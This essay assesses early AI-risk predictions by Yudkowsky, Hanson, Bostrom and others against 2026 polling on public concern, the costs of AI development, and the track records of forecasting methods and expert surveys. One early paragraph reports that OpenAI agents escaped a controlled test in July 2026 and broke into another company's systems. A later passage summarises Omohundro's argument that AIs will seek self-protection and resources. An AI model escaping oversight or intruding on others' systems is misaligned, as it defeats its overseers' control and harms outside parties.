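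Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Pew found less concern in many of 24 other countries. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025. In Britain, concern was rising by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. American polls cover the country where most leading developers are, but conclusions based on them may not apply elsewhere.

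### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory article on AI safety, describes an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical "warning shot" and reserves "fire alarm" for an event that people widely agree means AGI is near. The July attack was a warning shot in this sense, though much milder than the power station disaster that Yudkowsky's reader had imagined.

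It had little measurable effect on general opinion. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

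The three-point rise could therefore be chance. August is also a late starting point, since OpenAI had already discovered the attack in July.

Other polls do not show a clear jump either. In May, before the attack, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put the figure at 64% (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). The pollsters use different methods, so the lower figure does not prove that worry fell, but it does not support the idea that the attack caused a surge in worry.

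Even a clear rise in public concern would be hard to attribute to the attack alone, because other events could also have raised it. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July. In September, an Anthropic researcher quit over the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Then the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace.

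Those calls may have mattered more than the attack. In the poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of respondents had followed the news about them, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Yudkowsky argued that people respond to an alarm because it gives them permission to react. A company chief who asks for his own industry to slow down gives much the same permission, because nobody can easily dismiss him as ignorant of the technology.

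Support for slowing AI development has limits. In a September YouGov poll, very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue (The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026)).

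Concern that AI might end humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives, whereas a fire alarm would move everyone in the same direction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Trump's opposition to slowing down AI might explain part of the difference.

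### Worry is not the same as priority

People can be worried about something and still vote on other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from the weeks before the July attack. Human extinction because of AI seemed likely to 27% of them, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The numbers fall steadily as questions demand more commitment:

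| What people said in 2026 | Share | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| It is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | Los Angeles Times |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Roser |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% | Jain |

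A quarter of all voters in Jain's survey expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so roughly two thirds of the people who prioritized AI must have had some other reason.

Job losses are the most likely source of public concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years, 79% expected a reduction, up from 73% a year earlier.

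Electricity can rank above jobs when people have to choose a single worry about AI. In a poll that appeared in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. All three are more immediate concerns than losing control of AI.

Local opposition to data centres has turned some of this worry into votes. Neighbours complain about noise and the effect on their power bills. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Data centres were also an issue in major races before the November 2026 midterms.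 But a resident can oppose a noisy data centre without having any opinion about AGI, so these campaigns are weak evidence of fear of superintelligence.

Loss of control is still a common worry. Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, though even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about killer robots, and said there was nothing he could do about where AI was going.

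In the October poll that the Los Angeles Times published, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few people thought either party would handle it better. Voters who care about AI but see no difference between the parties on it have to choose a candidate for other reasons. AI's low priority in polls can therefore make people seem more indifferent than they are.

### Safety researchers caught off guard

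Many people who worked on AI risk did not expect public attention when it came. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a reader asked why nobody had prepared slogans, accessible explanations and political contacts years earlier.

A common explanation for the lack of preparation was that the field was tiny. A former employee of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion around 2019 about the growing hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The speaker had thought a public fight was fairly likely once AI became a mainstream worry. To prevent it, they had suggested helping people from each side attend the other's conferences, or writing papers that explained the concerns in the other side's language, but nobody had time. A project on how to talk to the public about AI risks got about a fifth of one junior person's working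 time and went nowhere.

Others had not thought the public would matter. They had pictured AGI coming suddenly out of somebody's basement, which would give voters no time to act after learning about powerful AI. Some people at MIRI and on LessWrong also resisted mass outreach because they feared it would lower the quality of the debate.

A researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream gradually, with demands growing as more people became convinced. The speed of the change surprised the researcher, who wished the field had prepared some very large requests beforehand. At least one person, a commenter connected with the Center for AI Safety, had anticipated the change. The commenter had noticed wealthy, well-informed people growing anxious before ChatGPT, and had moved from technical work to outreach during 2022.

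One participant disagreed that the field had failed. They thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, and that twenty years of groundwork had helped make worries about extinction respectable. The participants chose to join the discussion and were sharing personal recollections, so their comments can't show how common each view was.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* offers a more general explanation. Its author had failed to foresee the change in public awareness, and compared the mistake to early Covid forecasts that ignored how people would change their behaviour when hospitals filled up. A forecaster can be right about the technology and still imagine that machines will talk fluently without anyone outside the field reacting. A commenter called this tendency to underestimate how much people respond to a visible danger "sleepwalk bias".

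### Was Yudkowsky right anyway?

The assumption that the public would stay unconcerned about AI has failed. It was already doubtful in 2018, when most Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed, and by 2023 half of them were more concerned than excited about it. Early strategists seem to have shared this assumption, but none of them put it in writing, so its failure doesn't count against any particular author. A weaker version, that few people would make AI a priority, was still true in June 2026.

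Yudkowsky's main claim has held up so far, because he predicted a lack of agreement about AGI rather than a lack of concern. ChatGPT alarmed people but did not settle how close AGI was. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has passed several tests people once proposed, including chess, Go and the Turing test, and that each time most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Agreement could still come before AGI does, which would prove his claim wrong.

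His forecast about panic has not yet been tested, because so few people base their vote on worry about AI that it hardly amounts to a panic. The early signs are against the forecast, since concern jumped after a real advance in AI rather than after a film, and people worry about human survival as well as lesser dangers.

Polls also can't fully test Yudkowsky's argument, which was about people who hold back in front of others. Someone answering a survey is like the student alone in the smoky room, and might tell a pollster that AI could end humanity without ever mentioning it at work. Published polls may slowly change this by showing worried people how many others are worried too.

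The essay's weakest claim is that people need an agreed sign before they will act openly. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the extinction statement in 2023 without agreeing on a date, and most Americans who had an opinion in September 2026 supported slowing down. But his advice to start work without waiting for a signal looks better now than it did before ChatGPT. When the public began to worry, the people who had expected more time had few plans ready and almost nobody free to carry them out.

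## Did one mistaken assumption cause most of the misses?

Most of the failed predictions fit one assumption, that AGI would come from a few insights found by a small, cheap project that hardly anyone noticed. Such a project would need little hardware, voters would have no reason to worry about it, governments would have nothing to regulate, and if it succeeded, it would succeed alone. If that assumption was wrong, the early strategists made fewer separate errors than a list of their misses suggests.

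### Where the picture came from

Yudkowsky once hoped that his own group would be the small project. In 2001 he thought its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By 2005 he was describing the programmers he wanted to recruit, and he wrote that a deeper theory of AI would save time, so "the project may be able to get by with fewer people", though they would have to be brilliant.

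Garfinkel (2022) collected these passages in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He traced the basement picture to the AI of the time, which was more like ordinary programming than like machine learning. If people write an intelligent program line by line, progress depends on knowing what to write, and the computer only has to run the result.

Yudkowsky also argued from biology. He told Hanson that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that the brain does not look very complicated compared with a computer operating system. Garfinkel was willing to suppose that the genome limits how much code a human-level system requires, perhaps to about 10 million lines. But he pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle, because a short program may need enormous computation to learn anything.

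Gwern Branwen, a writer who defended Yudkowsky in the comments under Garfinkel's post, described current AI systems as "extremely simple generic architectures written down in a few dozen lines of code". Training one of the largest still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky was therefore close to right that AI would need little code, but wrong to infer that it would be cheap to build.

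A MIRI employee, also replying to Garfinkel, similarly argued that Yudkowsky was too confident that researchers could find a clean, understandable design for AGI and underestimated how easily they could find a messy one that relied on brute force. In the employee's view, this single misjudgement led him to underestimate computing power and overestimate self-improvement. The employee added that Yudkowsky had a low opinion of AI research in the 1990s and 2000s. A small team can plausibly overtake a neglected field but has much less chance in a crowded one, so Yudkowsky's picture depended on AI staying neglected until someone solved it.

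### From the picture to the predictions

| Part of the picture | Prediction it supports | Weak point in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A few insights are missing | AI advances suddenly | Weaker systems may be useful before anyone has the last insight |
| A few insights are missing | One team gets ahead alone | Simple ideas are easy to copy |
| The project is cheap | Hardware matters little | None, since the two claims are nearly the same |
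| Nobody notices the project | The public and governments do not react | They may react to earlier, weaker systems |

The weakest inference is that a few insights would produce a single leader. Gwern observed that rivals had quickly followed some advances in machine learning, because the algorithms are so simple that anyone who hears the idea knows most of it. A few simple insights favour one team only if it keeps them secret. An obscure team can do that more easily than a famous one, so the ideas of few insights, a single leader and an obscure team support each other.

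A cheap project is also easier to keep secret, since it needs no investors, customers or power stations. But expensive projects can be secret too. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and most of the world learned of it only when the first atomic bomb fell on Japan.

Some of the early predictions did not depend on this picture. Bostrom allowed for very large projects and expected governments to take them over. He based his case for a single winner on the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument is about people's fear of looking foolish, and would apply equally to a famous project with a huge budget. Some researchers who expected AI to become a mainstream worry gradually were also surprised by how quickly the public became concerned, so their mistake must have had another cause. The shared assumption explains Yudkowsky's misses better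 than those of the field as a whole.

### How cost made AI visible

OpenAI's history shows how this chain of assumptions failed. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, about as close to the predicted basement project as a well-funded lab could be. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language models, partly to fund more research.

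ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Within four months, Google opened its own chatbot to the public, and at the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The need for computing power had led to investors and paying customers, and the customers attracted rivals and regulators. Commerce explains only part of governments' interest in AI, because they had been publishing AI strategies since 2016.

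High costs alone would not have made AI development public. If language models had been useless until they reached human level, nobody would have paid for the early ones, and only a government or a very patient investor could have financed the rest. AGI might then have come from something like the Manhattan Project, which was expensive but secret. Yudkowsky was wrong about cost and about how useful a partly intelligent system would be. He could have made either mistake without the other, but both fit his view of intelligence as a compact mechanism that does little until the last piece is in place.

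### Why four misses can be close to one error

A small calculation shows how much a shared assumption matters. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecaster gives the basement picture a probability of 0.7 and makes four predictions. Each has a 0.9 chance of coming true if the picture is right and a 0.2 chance if it is wrong. Once the truth of the picture is fixed, the predictions succeed or fail independently. The chance that all four fail is

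0.7 × 0.1^4 + 0.3 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.12

Taken alone, each prediction fails with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. If the four had nothing in common, the chance that all of them fail would be

0.31^4 ≈ 0.009

The shared assumption makes a complete failure about 13 times as likely. The misses also become less surprising one by one:

| Prediction | Chance that it fails, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the picture is wrong, after this failure |
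|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 77% |
| Second | 64% | 96% |
| Third | 78% | 99.5% |
| Fourth | 80% | 99.9% |

The first two failures provide most of the evidence against the forecaster. They make it almost certain that the forecaster's overall view was wrong, and the remaining predictions fail largely as a result. Treating the four misses as four separate pieces of evidence therefore counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

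Correct predictions can also share a source. With the same numbers, all four predictions come true 46% of the time, compared with 23% if they were independent. Hanson's correct predictions about shared designs and computing power partly follow from his belief that a mind needs a lot of content and resources, so they deserve less credit than the same number of unrelated successes.

The calculation does not excuse overconfidence. A forecaster who gave the picture a 95% chance should have put the chance of all four predictions failing at about one in fifty, and one who gave it 70% should have put it at about one in eight. So it matters a lot how firmly the early authors believed in the picture, or whether they believed in it at all.

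### Were they planning for the worst case?

People sometimes study an unlikely case because early work could make the most difference there. With invented numbers again, suppose a sudden, secret takeoff has a 20% chance, and preparing for it now would reduce the risk of disaster in that case by 10 percentage points. A gradual, public takeoff has an 80% chance, but preparation now would reduce the risk by only 2 points, since many more people will work on the problem later. The expected benefits are

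sudden takeoff: 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points

gradual takeoff: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points

A researcher with these beliefs should work mainly on sudden takeoff even though they expect a gradual one. Critics who later read that research as a forecast would misjudge it.

Some early work examined scenarios that it did not forecast. Hanson wanted somebody to work on Yudkowsky's scenario although he thought it unlikely, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote about policy for superintelligence without predicting that it was coming. We therefore learn little about their judgement from the fact that a scenario has not happened.

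Yudkowsky's own words are much harder to defend in this way, because he was saying what he thought likely. On 1 December 2008 he called a fast, local jump "likely". In his 2011 debate with Hanson, he introduced the basement team as a picture of "how all this is likely to go down". In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he listed rapid or very large gains in AI capability among his premises, "under scenarios seeming more plausible than not", though Garfinkel, who cited the exchange, admitted that it leaves the speed unclear.

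The MIRI employee also partly supports Yudkowsky on a different point. As the employee remembered it, MIRI's usual summary was that AGI was not necessarily close, but that making it safe would take a long time, so people might have to start decades ahead. That is a sensible reason to start early even if AGI is distant, but it does not show that MIRI considered the basement scenario unlikely.

Garfinkel also argued that fast takeoff was a central premise of the early case for worrying about AI. Writers often argued first that takeoff would be fast, then built the rest of their case on it. Bostrom's book, for example, devotes two chapters to fast takeoff and decisive advantage before it explains why a superintelligence might have dangerous goals. A critic of the post replied that the danger looks much the same whether takeoff lasts one week or four years, because either could leave people too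 little time to correct a mistake. This defends the warning about AI, but only by treating the prediction of a takeoff within weeks as unnecessary.

### Could the picture fit a later stage?

The other defence is that the picture was premature rather than wrong. A company whose AI does nearly all of its research in secret might still make sudden, local progress without much new hardware. Because these features share a cause, seeing one would make the others more likely, just as one failure made others more likely in the calculation.

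However, the early picture could not fully return. The company would have spent billions on data centres before this stage began, so a team in a basement could not do the same. Governments and the public have also been reacting to AI for years, so they could hardly overlook such a company, even if they missed a particular breakthrough inside it.

A further insight also need not make progress local. In 2022 the MIRI employee wrote that GPT-3 was not a "baby AGI" and that the shortest path to AGI probably included at least one more key insight. The reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1 may be such an insight. If so, it was a short idea with large effects, much as Yudkowsky imagined, but other companies soon had it too.

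### What does a poor early record imply now?

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that people could only aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever would most improve humanity's poor chances. Garfinkel replied in June that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that many readers, especially newcomers, would adopt it because of who Yudkowsky was. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

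Garfinkel supported this with six examples that he acknowledged were cherry-picked. They included the forecast about Yudkowsky's own team and Yudkowsky's positions in the debate with Hanson. In the oldest example, last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology (the ability to build things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel also objected that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments about AI as nearly decisive despite important gaps.

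These six mistakes are not independent. The small-team forecast and the positions in the debate share the picture of AI being built in a basement, and the early arguments relied partly on fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is more informative than its age suggests. Misunderstanding AI can't explain that error, because the forecast concerned a different technology, yet it has the same dramatic form as his later warnings.

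#### Disputes about the evidence

Several readers thought the nanotechnology example was unfair. Yudkowsky wrote most of that text at about 17 and has long disowned his early work. One critic compared using the example to quoting someone's school essays. Garfinkel answered that very few young people decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The MIRI employee noted that Yudkowsky had since written a 20,000-word series of essays on his early errors. Garfinkel thought the essays mainly explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about AI, not what he had learned about forecasting technology.

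Another reader asked what an equally determined search would find about anyone else. An investigator hired to list every bad thing Alice has done will find something, and a short list might even improve her reputation. The number of mistakes means little unless we know how many such a search usually finds. Nobody in the discussion had done the same search on other well-known thinkers.

Readers disagreed about which predictions had failed. One cited Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that a self-improving AI would become superintelligent in 2020 as an obvious miss. Another called it a good prediction, since almost everyone else at the time would have given superintelligence in the 2020s virtually no chance. The date was wrong, but if superintelligence arrives before 2030, Yudkowsky will still have been much closer than most people who thought the question was silly.

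One objection would have removed failed predictions of extinction from the record altogether. If everyone had died, nobody would be here to notice that the prediction was right, so perhaps survival tells us nothing. Another reader answered with a story about two prisoners. One is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. The chance of surviving ten minutes with such a bomb is

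0.5^10 = 1/1,024

After twelve quiet hours, his friend should clearly doubt him. The reader who raised the objection accepted this. By the same reasoning, a failed prediction of extinction should count against the forecaster.

Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained how he chose his examples and had not properly supported his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

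#### Originality and calibration

In the most important objection, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had identified a hugely important problem before nearly anyone else, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with clean records have often avoided mistakes by never making a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still take his worldview very seriously.

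Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving reliable probabilities. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Other people raised their estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though not to 50%, and their doing so did not prove that 50% had been reasonable. Likewise, the growing number of researchers who worry about AI is stronger evidence that Yudkowsky chose an important subject than that he was right to be nearly certain of disaster.

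Ngo gave an example of why the exact numbers might not matter much. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, and everyone else gives them 10%. A reader halves his figure to allow for overconfidence and gives him 30% of the total weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

The result is about double the 10% the reader would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo thought choosing between projects usually involves uncertainties larger than a factor of two.

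Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one of 10,000 possible futures, but if the risk is below 50%, work on pandemics keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%. Even at 95%, work on pandemics would be only a twentieth as valuable as it would be without the risk from AI.

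Ngo's argument works best for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and Shah's for decisions that depend directly on the size of the risk. Yudkowsky's early record is a good reason to distrust his estimate of 95% or more, because he has been very confident and wrong before, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his warning that AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Most of his failed predictions were about what kind of project would build AGI, and an AI built by a large, famous company could just as easily have the wrong goals.

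## Which ways of forecasting did better, and which worse?

Yudkowsky's mistakes may have come as much from his method as from his confidence. He usually reasoned from a theory of what intelligence is, while other early strategists used history, computing trends, mathematical models of rivalry or surveys of researchers. These methods produced quite different results, and two of the five expectations weren't based on any method.

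### The methods behind the early predictions

One way to forecast is to start from a theory of what makes a mind capable, then work out what a machine with that property would do. Yudkowsky thought capability came from a few deep insights, and from this he derived three of the five expectations: a fast and local takeoff, a single leading project, and insight mattering more than computing power. All three have failed as descriptions of the years before human-level AI. Bostrom applied the same method more carefully in his takeoff equation, but its result depends on a quantity that nobody had measured.

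Historical analogy means predicting from similar past cases. Hanson noted that economic growth became dozens to hundreds of times faster with farming and again with industry, and he expected another such jump, with the growth again shared across an economy. Bostrom used the Cold War to estimate that a leading project would be months to years ahead. Both predictions have done fairly well, but a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any conclusion. Yudkowsky used human evolution, and Kokotajlo used the warships of 1870. MIRI's case studies of policy-makers were largely inconclusive. AI Impacts had less freedom to pick its cases because it checked 37 technological trends for sudden jumps.

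Extrapolation requires only a measured trend and a reason to think it will continue. Moravec used it to predict, correctly, that brain-scale hardware would be cheap in the 2020s. Training compute kept rising, as the 2018 trend suggested, but keeping up that pace soon became far too expensive. Extrapolation led forecasters away from the fifth expectation because they were relying on computing power.

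A formal model of competition specifies who the players are, what they want and what they know, and derives what each should do. The 2013 race model predicted that close rivals would neglect safety, which has partly held up. It could not predict whether there would be a single leader, because it assumed several teams and one winner.

Expert surveys combine the guesses of many researchers. None of the five expectations came from surveys, though Bostrom used them to check his own views. Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods before assuming that governments and the public would stay passive.

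| Method | Main predictions | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of intelligence | Fast, local takeoff; one project alone; insight over hardware | Failed before human level; not yet tested after it |
| Historical analogy | Hanson: improvements spread; Bostrom: leads of months to years | Held up for Hanson; partly held up for Bostrom |
| Extrapolation | Cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s; rapid growth in training compute | Held up for hardware; partly held up for compute |
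| Formal model of competition | Close rivals neglect safety | Partly held up |
| Expert surveys | Human-level AI around mid-century; dates for smaller milestones | Not yet tested for human-level AI; mixed for milestones |
| No method | Inattentive governments; an unconcerned public | Failed |

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, even among experts.

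People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. In the collection, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

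The study measured agreement better than accuracy. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and later ones could not yet be confirmed. The study still gives a good reason to distrust experts' dates, because people with real knowledge of when AI will arrive should agree more with one another than with journalists.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had hired the people who searched for the forecasts, and they may have found the ones that were easiest for them to find.

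Muehlhauser also looked at whether people in the field had always promised too much. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He thought the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The search for predictions had found only three published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Experts were already divided in 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so nearly three fifths of the respondents were too optimistic.

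### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Few AI forecasts can be scored yet, so Open Philanthropy paid for a study of forecasts on other subjects. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy and similar topics, all made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, that range applied instead.

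| Method | Successes | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Trends did about three times as well as expert opinion, which fits the early AI record. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the comparison is partly between that report and everything else. Results also varied a lot within a single method. Quantitative trends were right 68% of the time in a NASA study of space technology and 20% of the time in a United Nations study of farming. The ten-point gap between quantitative trends and models could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 14 points.

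Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were not clearly less accurate. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for those ten years ahead. However, the 30% rule allows more error in longer-range forecasts. A forecast can miss by nine years if the event is thirty years away, but by only three if it is ten years away. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, later wrote for Open Philanthropy that its results were "difficult to learn from".

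Experts did better in an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), which found that they were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is compatible with Mullins's finding, because an expert who correctly foresees an invention but gets the date wrong by fifteen years may fail Mullins's test. Early AI strategists show the same split. Moravec and Yudkowsky both expected machines to rival people when many experts did not take the idea seriously, but Yudkowsky's early dates were wrong.

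Forecasts about computers also tend to be easier than others. Albright (2002) reviewed technology forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80% of those on computing and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Moravec was therefore extrapolating in about the most favourable field, so his success is weaker evidence that other developments in AI can be forecast. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate, at 18%.

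### Are futurists any good?

Economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI in the long run by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. Karnofsky (2022) responded in *The track record of futurists seems fine* by looking at predictions from three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so nobody could accuse him of picking people who happened to be right. The research firm Arb spent about eight weeks searching roughly a third of the writers' nonfiction and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all for at least thirty years ahead.

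Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Getting half right is impressive only if the predictions were hard, so Arb also rated their difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were often detailed and surprising. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were things like the absence of time travel. Karnofsky concluded that casual guesses had done well enough for people to take more careful forecasts about AI seriously.

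In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and compared their techniques. He reached the opposite verdict, that their record was "overall quite bad", as *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises it. His choice of people matters because a futurist can become well known by being exciting, and exciting predictions are probably wrong more often than dull ones.

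Measured accuracy also depends on how predictions are scored. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was wrong only if "space travel" meant something closer to routine passenger flights.

### Models and judgement

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases in detail and concluded that predictions from models did better than predictions from judgement alone. Experts judge well when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. Someone predicting when AI will arrive gets almost no feedback, because the arrival happens only once.

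Armstrong and colleagues' best evidence comes from Kurzweil's 1999 book, which made many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from it in random order, making 531 judgements. They rated 27% of the statements true and 15% weakly true, or 42% together. Kurzweil himself judged 102 of 108 predictions right, or 127 of 147 by another count. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was good for such specific claims. They credited his model of continued exponential growth in computing, but distrusted his judgement because he had learned so little from his mistakes.

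They also proposed testing a trend whose cause is unknown by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes fairly well, since it needs little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's series of growth jumps does worse, because the ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal. The compute trend of 2018 was fragile by this test, because AI laboratories could not have kept doubling their spending every few months if they had already been spending a billion dollars on each training run.

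Another distinction in the paper helps explain why Yudkowsky's and Moravec's predictions did so differently. Some goals need "grind", meaning hard work and money, and others need insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. Moravec treated AI as mostly grind, while Yudkowsky treated it as mostly insight. AI turned out to need both, but after researchers discovered scaling laws in 2020, companies could plan and pay for much of the progress.

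Choosing the right forecaster beforehand would still have been difficult. In 1955, four leading scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction within two months. They had built computers and solved hard problems, and their plan was sensible and detailed. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He said that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, and that early successes would lead to disappointment. Dreyfus was largely right and the Dartmouth group was badly wrong, but anyone comparing their credentials would reasonably have trusted the Dartmouth group.

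The paper also considers a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that AIs with almost any goal will try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that AIs *could* develop these drives, but thought further assumptions were needed to claim that they very probably *would*. Theories of intelligence may generally be better for finding dangers than for estimating how likely they are.

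### How the expert surveys turned out

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Besides asking about human-level AI, they asked when AI would reach smaller milestones, and several of those predictions can now be checked.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | About 2022 | Too early: robots in 2025 demonstrations were still slower |
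| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | About 2022 | Unclear: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it was not the best and did not use video |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Too late: ChatGPT could do this in 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | Too late: in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90 |

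The researchers expected progress in language and mathematics to come later than it did, and progress in robotics to come sooner. The mathematics forecast was about 25 years too late, even though it came from people in the field and concerned a contest with clear rules.

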